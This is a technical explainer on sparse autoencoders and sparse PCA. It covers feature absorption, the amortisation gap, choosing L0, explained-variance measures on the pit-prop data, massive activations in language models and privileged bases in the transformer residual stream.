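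Such pairs occur in language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measures how close each latent comes to having an opposite by multiplying the similarity of the two latents' encoder rows by the similarity of their decoder columns. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9 out of 1, in both GPT-2 and Gemma. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already reported opposite latents in GPT-2 small. It attributed them to a failure of optimisation, since the less active latent of each pair looked uninterpretable. Dorrell's result explains the pairs without such a failure, but it doesn't explain why one latent in each pair should be harder to interpret.

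With two Gaussian factors of equal variance, the data form a round cloud with no features, yet adding latents lowers the loss. Suppose the decoder columns are evenly spaced around the circle and the codes are the sparsest that reconstruct each example exactly. An example's codes then sum to 1.27 times its length on average with four latents, and 1.05 times with eight. Each latent is active on half the examples in the first case and a quarter in the second. Dorrell shows that adding latents keeps lowering the loss until every ray of data has its own latent. A latent can therefore be rarely active even though the data contain no corresponding feature.

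### What one pass through the encoder misses

Two of the three features can also be active together. If the features at 15° and 135° are both present with size 1, the input is their sum, (0.26, 0.97). The code should be (1, 1, 0). The input alone determines this code, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring features and only one pair of non-negative amounts of those two produces it.

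The encoder gets this wrong when its rows are the true feature directions, because its outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which makes the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). Doubling the encoder rows would correct this example but would also double the code when only one feature is present. No encoder of this form can get every case right. The first latent must give 1 both for the first feature alone and for the first and second together, so its encoder row must be perpendicular to the second feature. By the same argument, the row must be perpendicular to the third. Those two features span the plane, so the row must be zero and the latent cannot respond to any input.

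O'Neill and colleagues prove that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, a single linear step followed by a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code, even where a full search could. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with earlier theorems showing that such an encoder can succeed on most examples if the codes are random and training starts near the right dictionary.

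Repeated passes can close the gap. In the example, the second pass adds half of the other latents' current codes to each latent to cancel the interference between them. With further passes, the first two codes rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and approach 1, while the third stays at zero.

Nelson and colleagues built an encoder of this kind with five passes and learned corrections. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, it cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. They also trained each autoencoder several times from different random starts and matched the latents between pairs of runs. For each example, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. Their encoder raised this overlap from 49% to almost 100%.

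The gain did not carry over to Pythia-160M. The error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap also fell, from 53% to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the more powerful encoder. Because reconstruction improved while the codes became less reproducible, closing the amortisation gap is not enough to determine which features a language model has.

Some information is lost before the input reaches any encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three directions 120° apart that are all active, with sizes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ReLU code is (0.3, 0, 0), which misses two of the three features. A full search would do better but would still miss one, returning (0.4, 0.2, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting the same amount from each size, here 0.3, leaves the input unchanged.

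### Choosing how many latents are active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too low damages the learned components. People often treat L0 as a free choice between simpler codes at a lower value and better reconstruction at a higher one.

Consider a dataset with two perpendicular features of size 1, A and B, where a third of the examples contain only A, a third contain only B, and a third contain both. An autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per example. If its decoder columns match the true features, it reconstructs only one of the two features in each mixed example, and the average squared error is 0.33. The best dictionary keeps the first column on A and tilts the second 32° from B towards A. The second latent then covers both the B-only and the mixed examples, which reduces the error to 0.13. The tilted column is the direction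 that PCA without centring would find for those examples.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in training. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average and one of them correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and the latent for each of the four features came to include part of the fifth. When the correlation was negative, the latents included the fifth feature with a negative sign. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder limited to an L0 of 5 reached an error of 2.73, while the true features under the same limit gave 4.88. Someone comparing dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

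An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but less severely, since many latents remain correct. This mixing is also easier to undo. Autoencoders whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose did not fully recover them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder columns. In their toy data, this similarity is lowest at the true L0, because mixing components makes the columns more alike. For layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the similarity jumps when L0 falls below about 200, and the latents predict known concepts best at roughly the same L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because one of the curves is nearly flat over a wide range. The method is better at showing that an L0 is too low than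 at finding the best one. Different latents may also need different thresholds, so a single global L0 may be too low for some and too high for others.

### When a general feature falls silent

Raising L0 does not remove another fault, which occurs when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so one would expect a latent for "short" and a latent for words starting with S to both be active on it. In practice the general latent often stays at zero on that word, and the specific one also reconstructs the "starts with S" feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this *feature absorption* and measures it with first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

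The L1 penalty favors absorption. Let the general feature be a unit vector g and the specific one a perpendicular unit vector s, which occurs only together with g. If each latent represents one feature, the code for an example with both is (1, 1), which adds up to 2. If the second decoder column points along g + s instead, a single code of 1.41 reconstructs the example exactly, and the first latent can be zero. The encoder can produce these codes with the rows g − s and 1.41s, since the first row gives 1 when only g is present and 0 when both are. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption lowers the L1 penalty by 29% on examples with both features and halves the number of active latents.

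Dorrell proves a stronger result for sparse coding with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is nested in another, meaning active only when the other is, whatever the angle between the two features. This result helps explain *feature splitting*, in which a latent for a broad concept in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger one. Among 3,700 latents for a layer of GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no nested pairs on text like the training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

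The absence of nested latents is therefore no evidence that a language model lacks nested concepts. Someone who uses the S latent to find words starting with S will also miss some of them, and the latent's most active examples won't show that any are missing. Matryoshka autoencoders counter this by training the smallest dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. If that dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one, the squared error on "short" is 2 when the general latent stays at zero and 1 when it activates.

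### When the true directions can be recovered

Recovery has two parts, since the codes must be unique for a given dictionary and the dictionary itself must be unique. For the first part, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses the *spark*, the smallest number of decoder columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no input has two different codes with at most m nonzero entries each. Any two of the three features in the plane are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and codes with one nonzero entry are unique. (The pairs above were unique only because their amounts could not be negative.)

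Computing the spark is NP-hard, so people use cruder conditions. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a code is unique if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two columns. With μ = 0.1, that guarantees uniqueness for at most five active components, far fewer than the tens or hundreds that autoencoders for language models use. If two latents point in nearly opposite directions, μ is close to 1, and the guarantee covers only codes with at most one active component.

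Cui and colleagues prove that the true features are the only optimal dictionary for a simple autoencoder with the right number of latents if two conditions hold. The features must be so rare that practically no two are active together, and no two of their directions may have a positive dot product. The three-direction example meets both conditions. A language model is unlikely to meet the second, because a p-dimensional space has room for at most 2p such directions. For the 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, the limit is 1,536, which is fewer than the 4,096 latents in Nelson and colleagues' autoencoders.

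Other results allow several features to be active at once but require them to combine in varied ways. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. It limits the number of features per example and requires at least as many examples as features. Dorrell gives a condition under which features are stable, meaning that small changes to the dictionary do not improve the loss. The condition is that whenever one feature is absent, the others still vary over their full range. Independent rare features meet this condition, but a nested pair does not.

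Nelson and colleagues study when two training runs will give nearly the same result. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features. Their theorem requires a low reconstruction error, decoder columns that are nearly perpendicular whenever they are active on the same example or on two randomly drawn examples, and features that occur in many different combinations. They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reach the same error with different codes.

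In practice, these conditions are far from met. In two runs of a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, the matched decoder columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40%. AbsTopK, which needs no opposite pairs, raised the overlap to 63% but also slightly increased the error. With AbsTopK, more than a third of the latents active in either run still had no active counterpart in the other.

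## What sparsity costs in explained variance

Sparsity usually makes the reconstruction worse, which people report as a drop in explained variance. Sparse PCA can never explain more variance than ordinary PCA with the same number of components. Both reconstruct the data from k columns of scores, and the first k principal components already give the best such reconstruction, so limiting the weights or loadings can't improve on it. The loss is zero if sparse weights happen to produce scores that span the same space as PCA's, for instance when one variable duplicates a mixture of others. Otherwise explained variance falls, but the apparent size of the drop depends a good deal on how one measures it.

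### The variance of a component and the variance it explains

In ordinary PCA, a component's variance equals the variance it explains. With sparse weights the two come apart. In the earlier pair of variables with variances 5 and 2 and a covariance of 2, the component with weights (1, 0) has 71% of the total variance but explains 83%, because it also reconstructs part of x₂. In general, a component with weights w explains

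wᵀSSw / wᵀSw

which is the sum of the variables' squared covariances with the score, divided by the score's variance. For weights of length 1, this is never less than the component's variance, wᵀSw, and the two are equal only if w is an eigenvector of S. Giovanni Merola (2014), in the preprint *Sparse Principal Component Analysis: a Least Squares approximation approach*, objects that most sparse PCA methods maximise the component's variance, although only the variance it explains matters for summarising the data.

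In the ten-variable example with three hidden factors, two ordinary components explain 99.6% of the total variance. Merola calculates that two sparse components, the first on X₅ to X₈ and the second on X₁ to X₄, explain 99.4%. The sparse components' own variances add up to only 80.4% of the total, which makes the loss from sparsity look like 19 points. The two figures for the sparse components differ because the first component also reconstructs most of X₉ and X₁₀, which have zero weights but large loadings on it.

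He also finds that two variables alone, X₁₀ and X₄, explain 99.3% of the variance. Zou and colleagues criticized thresholding for choosing X₁₀, among other variables. X₁₀ explains a lot of the variance because it partly reflects both main factors. High explained variance is therefore no evidence that a method has found the variables people would consider right.

### Adjusted variance

Sparse components usually have correlated scores, so adding up their variances can count the same variance twice. For example, using the weights (1, 0) for both components would give 5 + 5 = 10, or 143% of the total variance. Ordinary PCA avoids this because its weight vectors are perpendicular and its scores are uncorrelated, and no other set of components has both properties.

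Zou and colleagues therefore credit each component only with what the earlier ones do not already contain:

1. Count the variance of the first component in full.
2. Regress the second component's scores on the first's, and count only the variance of the residual.
3. Regress the third on the first two, count the variance of the residual, and continue in the same way.

For two components with scores t₁ and t₂, the total is

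Var(t₁) + Var(t₂) − Cov(t₁, t₂)² / Var(t₁)

This is the *adjusted variance*. The QR factorisation of the score table, T = QR, does all the regressions at once. The columns of Q are orthonormal, R is zero below its diagonal, and the squared diagonal entries of R are the adjusted variances. If the scores are uncorrelated, the total is the plain sum of their variances. For the duplicated component, the second residual is zero, so the method gives the correct total of 5.

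The adjustment can also subtract too much. Suppose the two components are x₁ and x₂, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). They reproduce both variables exactly and so explain 100% of the variance, yet the adjusted variance is 5 + 2 − 4/5 = 6.2, or 89%. Taking x₂ first gives 2 + 5 − 4/2 = 5, or 71%.

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015) object to this dependence on order, among other things, in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*. Zou and colleagues consider it harmless because PCA supplies a natural order. But even in that order, the example falls 11 points short, because the residual variance of a score is not the variance it explains in the table. With unit-length weights, the adjusted variance cannot exceed the variance explained with the best loadings, so it is safest to read it as a lower bound.

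Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis instead regress all the variables on all the scores together and report the remaining squared error. This error does not depend on the order of the components, and it is well defined even when they are correlated.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

Another version of the problem arises if the sparse vectors serve as loadings. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019), in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*, ask which scores then belong to them. In ordinary PCA the scores are XP, where P holds the loadings, but this relies on the columns of P being orthonormal. In general, the scores with the smallest squared error are

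T = XP(PᵀP)⁻¹

(with a generalised inverse if PᵀP has no ordinary one).

For the row (1, 1) and the loading vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the ordinary PCA formula takes the dot product of the row with each vector. This gives scores of 1 and 1.41, which rebuild the row as (2, 1). The correct scores are 0 and 1.41, which rebuild it exactly. The correct first score would be 1 if the first component were used alone, but adding the second changes it to 0, so the correct scores can't be computed one component at a time.

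Explained variance is then the sum of squares of the rebuilt table. Adding the sum of squared residuals should give the total sum of squares. With the wrong scores in the example, the two parts are 5 and 1, which add up to 6, three times the row's squared length of 2. Camacho and colleagues applied the same check to a small noise-free table with three overlapping components. The table below gives their results for Zou and colleagues' method, where the correct answer is 1.

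| How explained variance is measured, before adding the residuals | Scores XP | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares of the rebuilt table | 2.55 | 1.00 |
| Sum of the scores' variances | 1.77 | 0.86 |
| Adjusted variance | 1.27 | 0.82 |

In 100 larger simulated tables, also without noise, only the first measure with corrected scores always equaled 1. The paper therefore calls the adjusted variance "generally incorrect". The correction mattered most for methods that estimate all components together. In the small table, it made almost no difference for methods that extract components one by one.

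They also warn that scatter plots of the scores draw the components as perpendicular axes, which makes distances between points misleading if the loadings are not perpendicular. Correlations between scores can mislead too. In the small table, the true scores had an average absolute correlation of 0.43, but Zou and colleagues' method gave 0.84, and methods that force the scores to be uncorrelated gave 0.

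Camacho and colleagues fix the sparse vectors as loadings and fit the scores, while Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis fix them as weights and fit the loadings. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. In the two-variable table, the vector (1, 0) explains 71% of the variance when used as loadings and 83% when used as weights.

### The pit props

The pit-prop data, with 13 measurements on each of 180 props, show how much these choices matter. The measurements are standardised, so each contributes 1/13, or 7.7%, of the total variance. The table gives the results Zou and colleagues published for six components, plus plain sums calculated from their figures for the separate components.

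| Method | Nonzero weights | Plain sum of variances | Adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 78 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Zou and colleagues' sparse PCA | 18 | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| SCoTLASS, t = 1.75 | 47 | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Thresholding | 18 | 82.2% | 71.9% |
| Thresholding | 47 | 82.2% | 80.2% |

(The adjusted variances of the six components in the fourth row actually add up to 72.9%, so the published total seems to contain a slip.)

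The six components have only 18 nonzero weights in total, so they are easy to survey. The first component uses seven variables, led by top diameter and length. The second consists almost entirely of moisture content and specific gravity, and the third mainly of oven-dry specific gravity and the two counts of annual rings. The last three use one variable each: the length of clear wood, the knots per whorl and the knot diameter. Zou and colleagues used plots to choose penalties so that each sparse approximation explained nearly as much variance as the ordinary component.

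Their method explains 6.5 percentage points more adjusted variance than SCoTLASS, with fewer than half as many nonzero weights. It explains 3 or 4 points more than thresholding at the same sparsity. When thresholding and SCoTLASS both keep 47 weights, thresholding explains 11 points more.

Much of the gap between the two lasso methods comes from the adjustment, though. SCoTLASS forces its weight vectors to be perpendicular. For perpendicular unit vectors, the plain sum of variances is exactly the variance explained when the weights also serve as loadings, however correlated the scores are. That sum is 80.0% for SCoTLASS. The weight vectors of sparse PCA, Zou and colleagues' method, are almost perpendicular too (no two have a cosine above about 0.015), so its sum of 80.5% is very nearly right. The two methods therefore reconstruct the data about equally well when the weights are reused as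 loadings, and sparse PCA's advantage is that it needs 18 nonzero weights rather than 47. Using the best loadings could only improve both results, up to PCA's limit of 86.9%, so sparse PCA explains at most about 6 points less variance than PCA, rather than 11.

This argument doesn't apply to thresholding. The second thresholded component includes knots per whorl and knot diameter, which are also the fifth and sixth components, so the plain sum of 82.2% counts some variance twice.

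d'Aspremont and colleagues tried to match sparse PCA's explained variance with still fewer weights. They set targets of 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 for the semidefinite method, 12 in all, and plotted a cumulative variance close to that of Zou and colleagues' method. The targets are not the actual counts. The first three components have 6, 2 and 3 nonzero weights, against 7, 4 and 4 for sparse PCA, although one of the 11 is only 0.012. Raising the first target from 5 to 6 gave a cumulative variance above sparse PCA's at every number of components. They measured variance in the subspace that the components span, so their curves are not directly comparable with the adjusted variances in the table.

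They also quote 78.2% for SCoTLASS, citing a 2004 version of Zou and colleagues' paper, but the table in the published 2006 version has 69.3%. The difference reverses the ranking, because 78.2% would put SCoTLASS ahead of sparse PCA, which has 75.8%. The published figure is the right one for comparing adjusted variances.

### How few variables are enough

A table of thirteen measurements has little to discard, but larger tables often contain many redundant variables and can lose much less explained variance for each loading set to zero. In the table of 144 samples and 16,063 genes, the first ordinary component explains 46% of the variance. Zou and colleagues kept about 400 genes, or 2.5%, and still explained 40%. Plain thresholding explained slightly more at every number of genes, and they concede that it is a reasonable method if explained variance and sparsity are the only concerns.

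Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis prove that the number of variables needed does not have to grow with the width of the table. For k components with at most r nonzero weights each, where r is more than 5k, their randomised algorithm has an expected squared error of at most

(1 + 5k/(r − 5k)) × the error of PCA with k components

Setting r = 5k + 5k/ε is enough to come within a factor of 1 + ε of PCA's error. A slower version needs an r of only about 2k/ε.

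The algorithm first picks r columns whose linear combinations can approximate the whole table well. It then finds the best rank-k approximation within those combinations and converts that approximation into k sets of weights. All k components draw on the same r columns, so only r variables need to be measured, but a single component may use all of them. A second version builds the components one at a time, which can make the early ones sparser but weakens the guarantee.

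No method can do fundamentally better on every table, because for some data any encoder within a factor of 1 + ε must use at least k/ε variables in total. For one component (k = 1) and ε = 0.1, that means at least 10 variables in the worst case, while the simple guarantee requires 55.

The guarantee is surprisingly strong for the gene data. PCA's first component leaves 54% of the variance unexplained. With 55 genes, the expected error is at most 1.1 times that, or 59.4%, so the sparse component explains at least 40.6% on average over the algorithm's random choices. That is as much as the 400 genes above explain. Part of the difference between 55 and 400 genes may come from how explained variance is measured, because the guarantee allows the best loadings. Because the guarantee is relative to PCA's error, it is weak when PCA explains little variance. If PCA explains only 10%, an error 1.1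 times as large leaves 1% explained.

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis tested their method with two components on the pit props dataset and two gene datasets, and it had a lower reconstruction error than three competing methods. The competing methods had higher explained variance when the weights were also used as the loadings, but explained variance calculated this way is close to what those methods maximise.

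The two criteria also led to different variables. One competing method put top diameter and length in its first component and moisture content and specific gravity in its second. The new algorithm used length, maximum bow and knot diameter in both components and added specific gravity in the second. Combining variables that rise and fall together increases a component's variance, so maximising variance tends to group similar variables. A variable that repeats another adds almost nothing to the reconstruction, so minimising the error tends to select variables that complement one another.

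### What an autoencoder's percentage measures

For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually report the *fraction of variance unexplained*, which is one minus the fraction explained. They compute it directly from the reconstruction, so they don't have to add up the variances of correlated latents.

PCA with the same number of components is no longer a useful limit on explained variance, since p principal components reproduce p-dimensional data exactly. An autoencoder with 2p latents could also do this by giving each axis a pair of opposite latents, if enough latents could be active at once. The autoencoder loses variance because it can use only a few latents per example, and because its encoder and training are imperfect.

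The natural way to show how much explained variance is lost to sparsity is to plot error against L0. Suppose an example consists of the amounts 3, 2, 1 and 1 on four perpendicular latents, so its squared length is 15. Keeping only the largest amount leaves 40% unexplained, keeping two leaves 13%, and keeping three leaves 7%. To draw a real curve, researchers train an autoencoder at each of several L0 values and combine the errors from many examples. When comparing designs, they prefer the one with the lower curve.

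Delisle and Tan (2026) report recent figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly at one point on this curve. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on a middle layer of each of ten language models. With the highest-variance direction excluded, for reasons given below, the autoencoders missed 12% to 33% of the variance, with about 14% missed on GPT-2. A Gated autoencoder with an average of 56.8 active latents missed 15.7% on the same model, but it also used fewer latents, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which design is better.

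Even a lower curve at every L0 would not prove that the latents are right, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data showed. Squared error also gives little weight to directions with little variance, and a language model may depend heavily on them. Researchers therefore also replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. They usually report the increase in *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Delisle and Tan call this increase the *splice cost*. An increase of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token falls by about 10%. An analyst could measure the splice cost of a PCA reconstruction of activations in the same way, but not for data such as the pit props table, which has no downstream model.

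### One direction that hides the rest

Explained variance can be almost meaningless if one direction contains nearly all the variance. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. These *massive activations* help create attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of the ten models they studied, the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

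Let w₁ be that component's share. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

total unexplained = w₁ × (unexplained along the first component) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained elsewhere)

The autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. The reported error is then about 1 − w₁ times the error on the other components. If the first component holds 99% of the variance (w₁ = 0.99) and the autoencoder misses 30% of the rest, the reported explained variance will be 99.7%.

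The worst case was Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Its autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first principal component, about 890 times the reported error. Ordinary PCA with a single component would explain 99.9% of the total, so an autoencoder with 14,336 latents seems to add almost nothing, although it reconstructs two thirds of the remaining variance.

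The same direction also causes training runs to differ in which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the cross-entropy rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as shared if another run, from a different random start, had a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents were shared, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

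Their explanation is that many exact reconstructions of one direction are equally good under TopK. Suppose the activation is 10 units along (1, 0). One latent pointing that way can reproduce it with a code of 10. Two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reproduce it, with codes of 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Each run produces a different set of these partial latents, typically 38 to 106, or about 1% of the dictionary.

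Setting one latent of the pair to zero leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), which halves the intended value and adds an error in a new direction that the removed latent had cancelled. In four models, removing only the part of a top latent's contribution outside the first component caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. These latents therefore appear important largely because removing one breaks the cancellation.

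An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, because the codes in the example add up to 10 for the single latent and 12.5 for the pair. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the agreement among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1%. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had agreement of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. The newer designs that drop the penalty to avoid shrinkage therefore also lose a useful way to break such ties.

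Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's projection onto the first component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the projection back to the output. The table shows the effects.

| Measure | Standard | First component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 latents shared, in the affected models | 4% to 39.5% | 73% to 99.5% |
| Error outside the first component, all tested models | – | 0.8% to 33.9% lower |
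| Splice cost | – | up to 44% lower |
| All latents shared between runs | – | still only 44% to 68% |

The reconstruction improves because the autoencoder no longer wastes latents on the first component. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of a standard autoencoder's 64 active latents were partly aligned with that component in the three models checked. The comparison slightly favours the new version because it stores the projection onto the component as an extra number. With 63 latents plus the projection, it kept 68% to 80% of the improvement on three models and 99.4% on Qwen.

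The remedy makes the top-ranked latents reproducible, but a large part of the dictionary still differs from run to run, as the last row shows. With the remedy, automatic descriptions of the top latents became more accurate on five models but less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy across four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

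For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking, which requires no retraining and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur between runs.

Most of these experiments used fairly small autoencoders, with four latents per dimension and five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The problem with explained variance also affects some published dictionaries, but its size depends on preprocessing. On unfiltered activations, Qwen Scope's error outside the first component was typically 99 times its total error. Removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme norms made the two errors almost the same. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component held only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top latents recurred without any remedy.

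### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

Comparing the 75.8% of variance explained by six sparse components of the pit props with the 99.96% explained by a Qwen autoencoder does not show which kind of sparsity loses more variance, because the autoencoder stores far more numbers. Sparse PCA describes each prop with six numbers. The autoencoder describes each token with up to 64 numbers and must also record which of its 14,336 latents they belong to, which takes about 590 bits, or as much space as 18 more 32-bit numbers. It also needs 51 million loadings, stored once for the whole dataset, while 64 sparse principal components of the same layer would need at most 229,000.

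The denominators also differ. Standardising the pit-prop measurements prevents any one of them from dominating the total variance, but a single direction dominates Qwen's raw activations. In one experiment on Qwen, Delisle and Tan rescaled the principal components to have more equal variances before training. This cut the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its standard value.

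A fair comparison would fit both methods to the same activations, with the same centring and scaling, and test them on new examples. It would measure squared error from the best available reconstruction, rather than adjusted variance, and report the dominant direction separately. Both methods would store the same amount of information per example, and the results would include dictionary size and the number of nonzero weights. For a language model, the results would also include the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations.

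Delisle and Tan come closest to comparing the two kinds of sparsity. They test autoencoders against two PCA baselines, one that uses the same 64 principal components for every token and one that chooses 64 components separately for each token. The autoencoders reconstructed the variance outside the first component better than both. A sparse PCA with 64 components would be unlikely to beat ordinary PCA, so at an equal number of active components, sparse codes appear to lose less explained variance than sparse weights on these activations. Counting the information about which latents are active would narrow the gap, because fixed PCA could then use about 82 components instead of 64.

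## When few inputs make a component understandable

People give up some explained variance in the hope of understanding the components, and sparse loadings, in the broad sense, offer a direct way to do so. Anyone who knows what moisture content and specific gravity are can understand the second sparse component of the pit props from the measurements it combines, without looking at any props, and can object if the combination makes no sense. To score a new prop, they need to take only those measurements, and they can work out the score by hand and see which measurement raised it. d'Aspremont and colleagues add an example from finance. A trading strategy built on a component has to trade every asset with a nonzero weight, so fewer nonzero weights mean lower transaction costs.

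The list of weights also defines the score completely, so it applies equally to new examples. An autoencoder's latent is harder to understand from its weights, because its encoder row usually uses every input dimension. People instead infer its meaning from the examples that activate it, and they can be wrong. For example, one latent appears to detect words starting with S but stays at zero on "short".

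As d'Aspremont and colleagues state in their introduction, this case for sparse loadings holds only if the coordinate axes have a physical meaning, as they do when each axis is a gene. Otherwise, knowing which few axes make up a component doesn't help explain it.

### Turning the axes

Take four uncorrelated input dimensions, the first with variance 2 and the others with variance 1. The first principal component is simply x₁, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0). Now describe the same data in turned axes:

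y₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)
y₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)
y₃ = ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)
y₄ = ½(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)

This is a rotation, so it preserves lengths and angles. Since x₁ = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄), the same component now has the weights (½, ½, ½, ½).

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the first component | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Variance | 2 | 2 |
| Cardinality | 1 | 4 |
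| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 2 |
| Greatest variance using one variable | 2 | 1.25 |
| Greatest variance using at most two variables | 2 | 1.5 |

Ordinary PCA finds the same component in both the original and the rotated axes. Sparse PCA finds it easily in the original axes, but the component's L1 penalty is twice as high in the rotated axes. If sparse PCA is limited to one variable there, it can only select one of four variables with a variance of 1.25 each, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

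Rotating the data does not change the loss an autoencoder can reach. Suppose a rotation R turns each row x into Rx. If the encoder E becomes ERᵀ, the decoder D becomes RD and the offset b becomes Rb, then the encoder computes ERᵀRx = Ex, because RᵀR is the identity. The codes are therefore the same as before, and so is any penalty or limit on them. The new error is R times the old one, so it has the same length, and the columns of the decoder still have length 1. The loss therefore does not depend on whether the input axes are meaningful or arbitrary.

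The effect on sparse PCA is much larger in high dimensions. A random unit vector in p dimensions has practically no zero coordinates, and the absolute values of its coordinates add up to about 0.8√p. For a layer with 768 dimensions, that sum is about 22, compared with 1 for a unit vector along an axis.

### Privileged bases

A *privileged basis* is a set of axes, each of which we can expect to have some meaning or special property that arbitrary directions lack. Genes are a good candidate, since each has its own name and product. But genes work in groups, so a biological process may well be a direction across many of them. Some gene tables also have a column for each probe on the measuring chip rather than for each gene. The autism data that Guerra-Urzola and colleagues analysed have 43,893 such columns but only 18,498 distinct genes.

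Pixels also form a privileged basis, because each has its own position and neighbours in the image. But we can learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from the brightness of one pixel. A few pixels become informative when they are adjacent and form a shape.

The choice of axes changes what a neural network computes because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

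The *residual stream* of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is different. It is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and write through full matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same network in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, but found that the coordinates in trained networks are not arbitrary. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would normally spread over many coordinates.

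They also measured *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. Without a privileged basis, the coordinates of a token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the vectors.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the axis-dependent part of the normalisation step made no real difference. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which rules out rounding errors when the model runs as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It predicted text just as well, but the heavy tails disappeared from the stream and remained in the basis the layers computed in. When every read and write used a different rotation, the heavy tails almost vanished from that basis too.

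The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the step for each parameter by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step goes in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step follows the gradient exactly. Elhage and colleagues did not prove that Adam was responsible. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduces the outlying coordinates in a model of 12 million parameters, in under 15 minutes of training, and attributes them to Adam.

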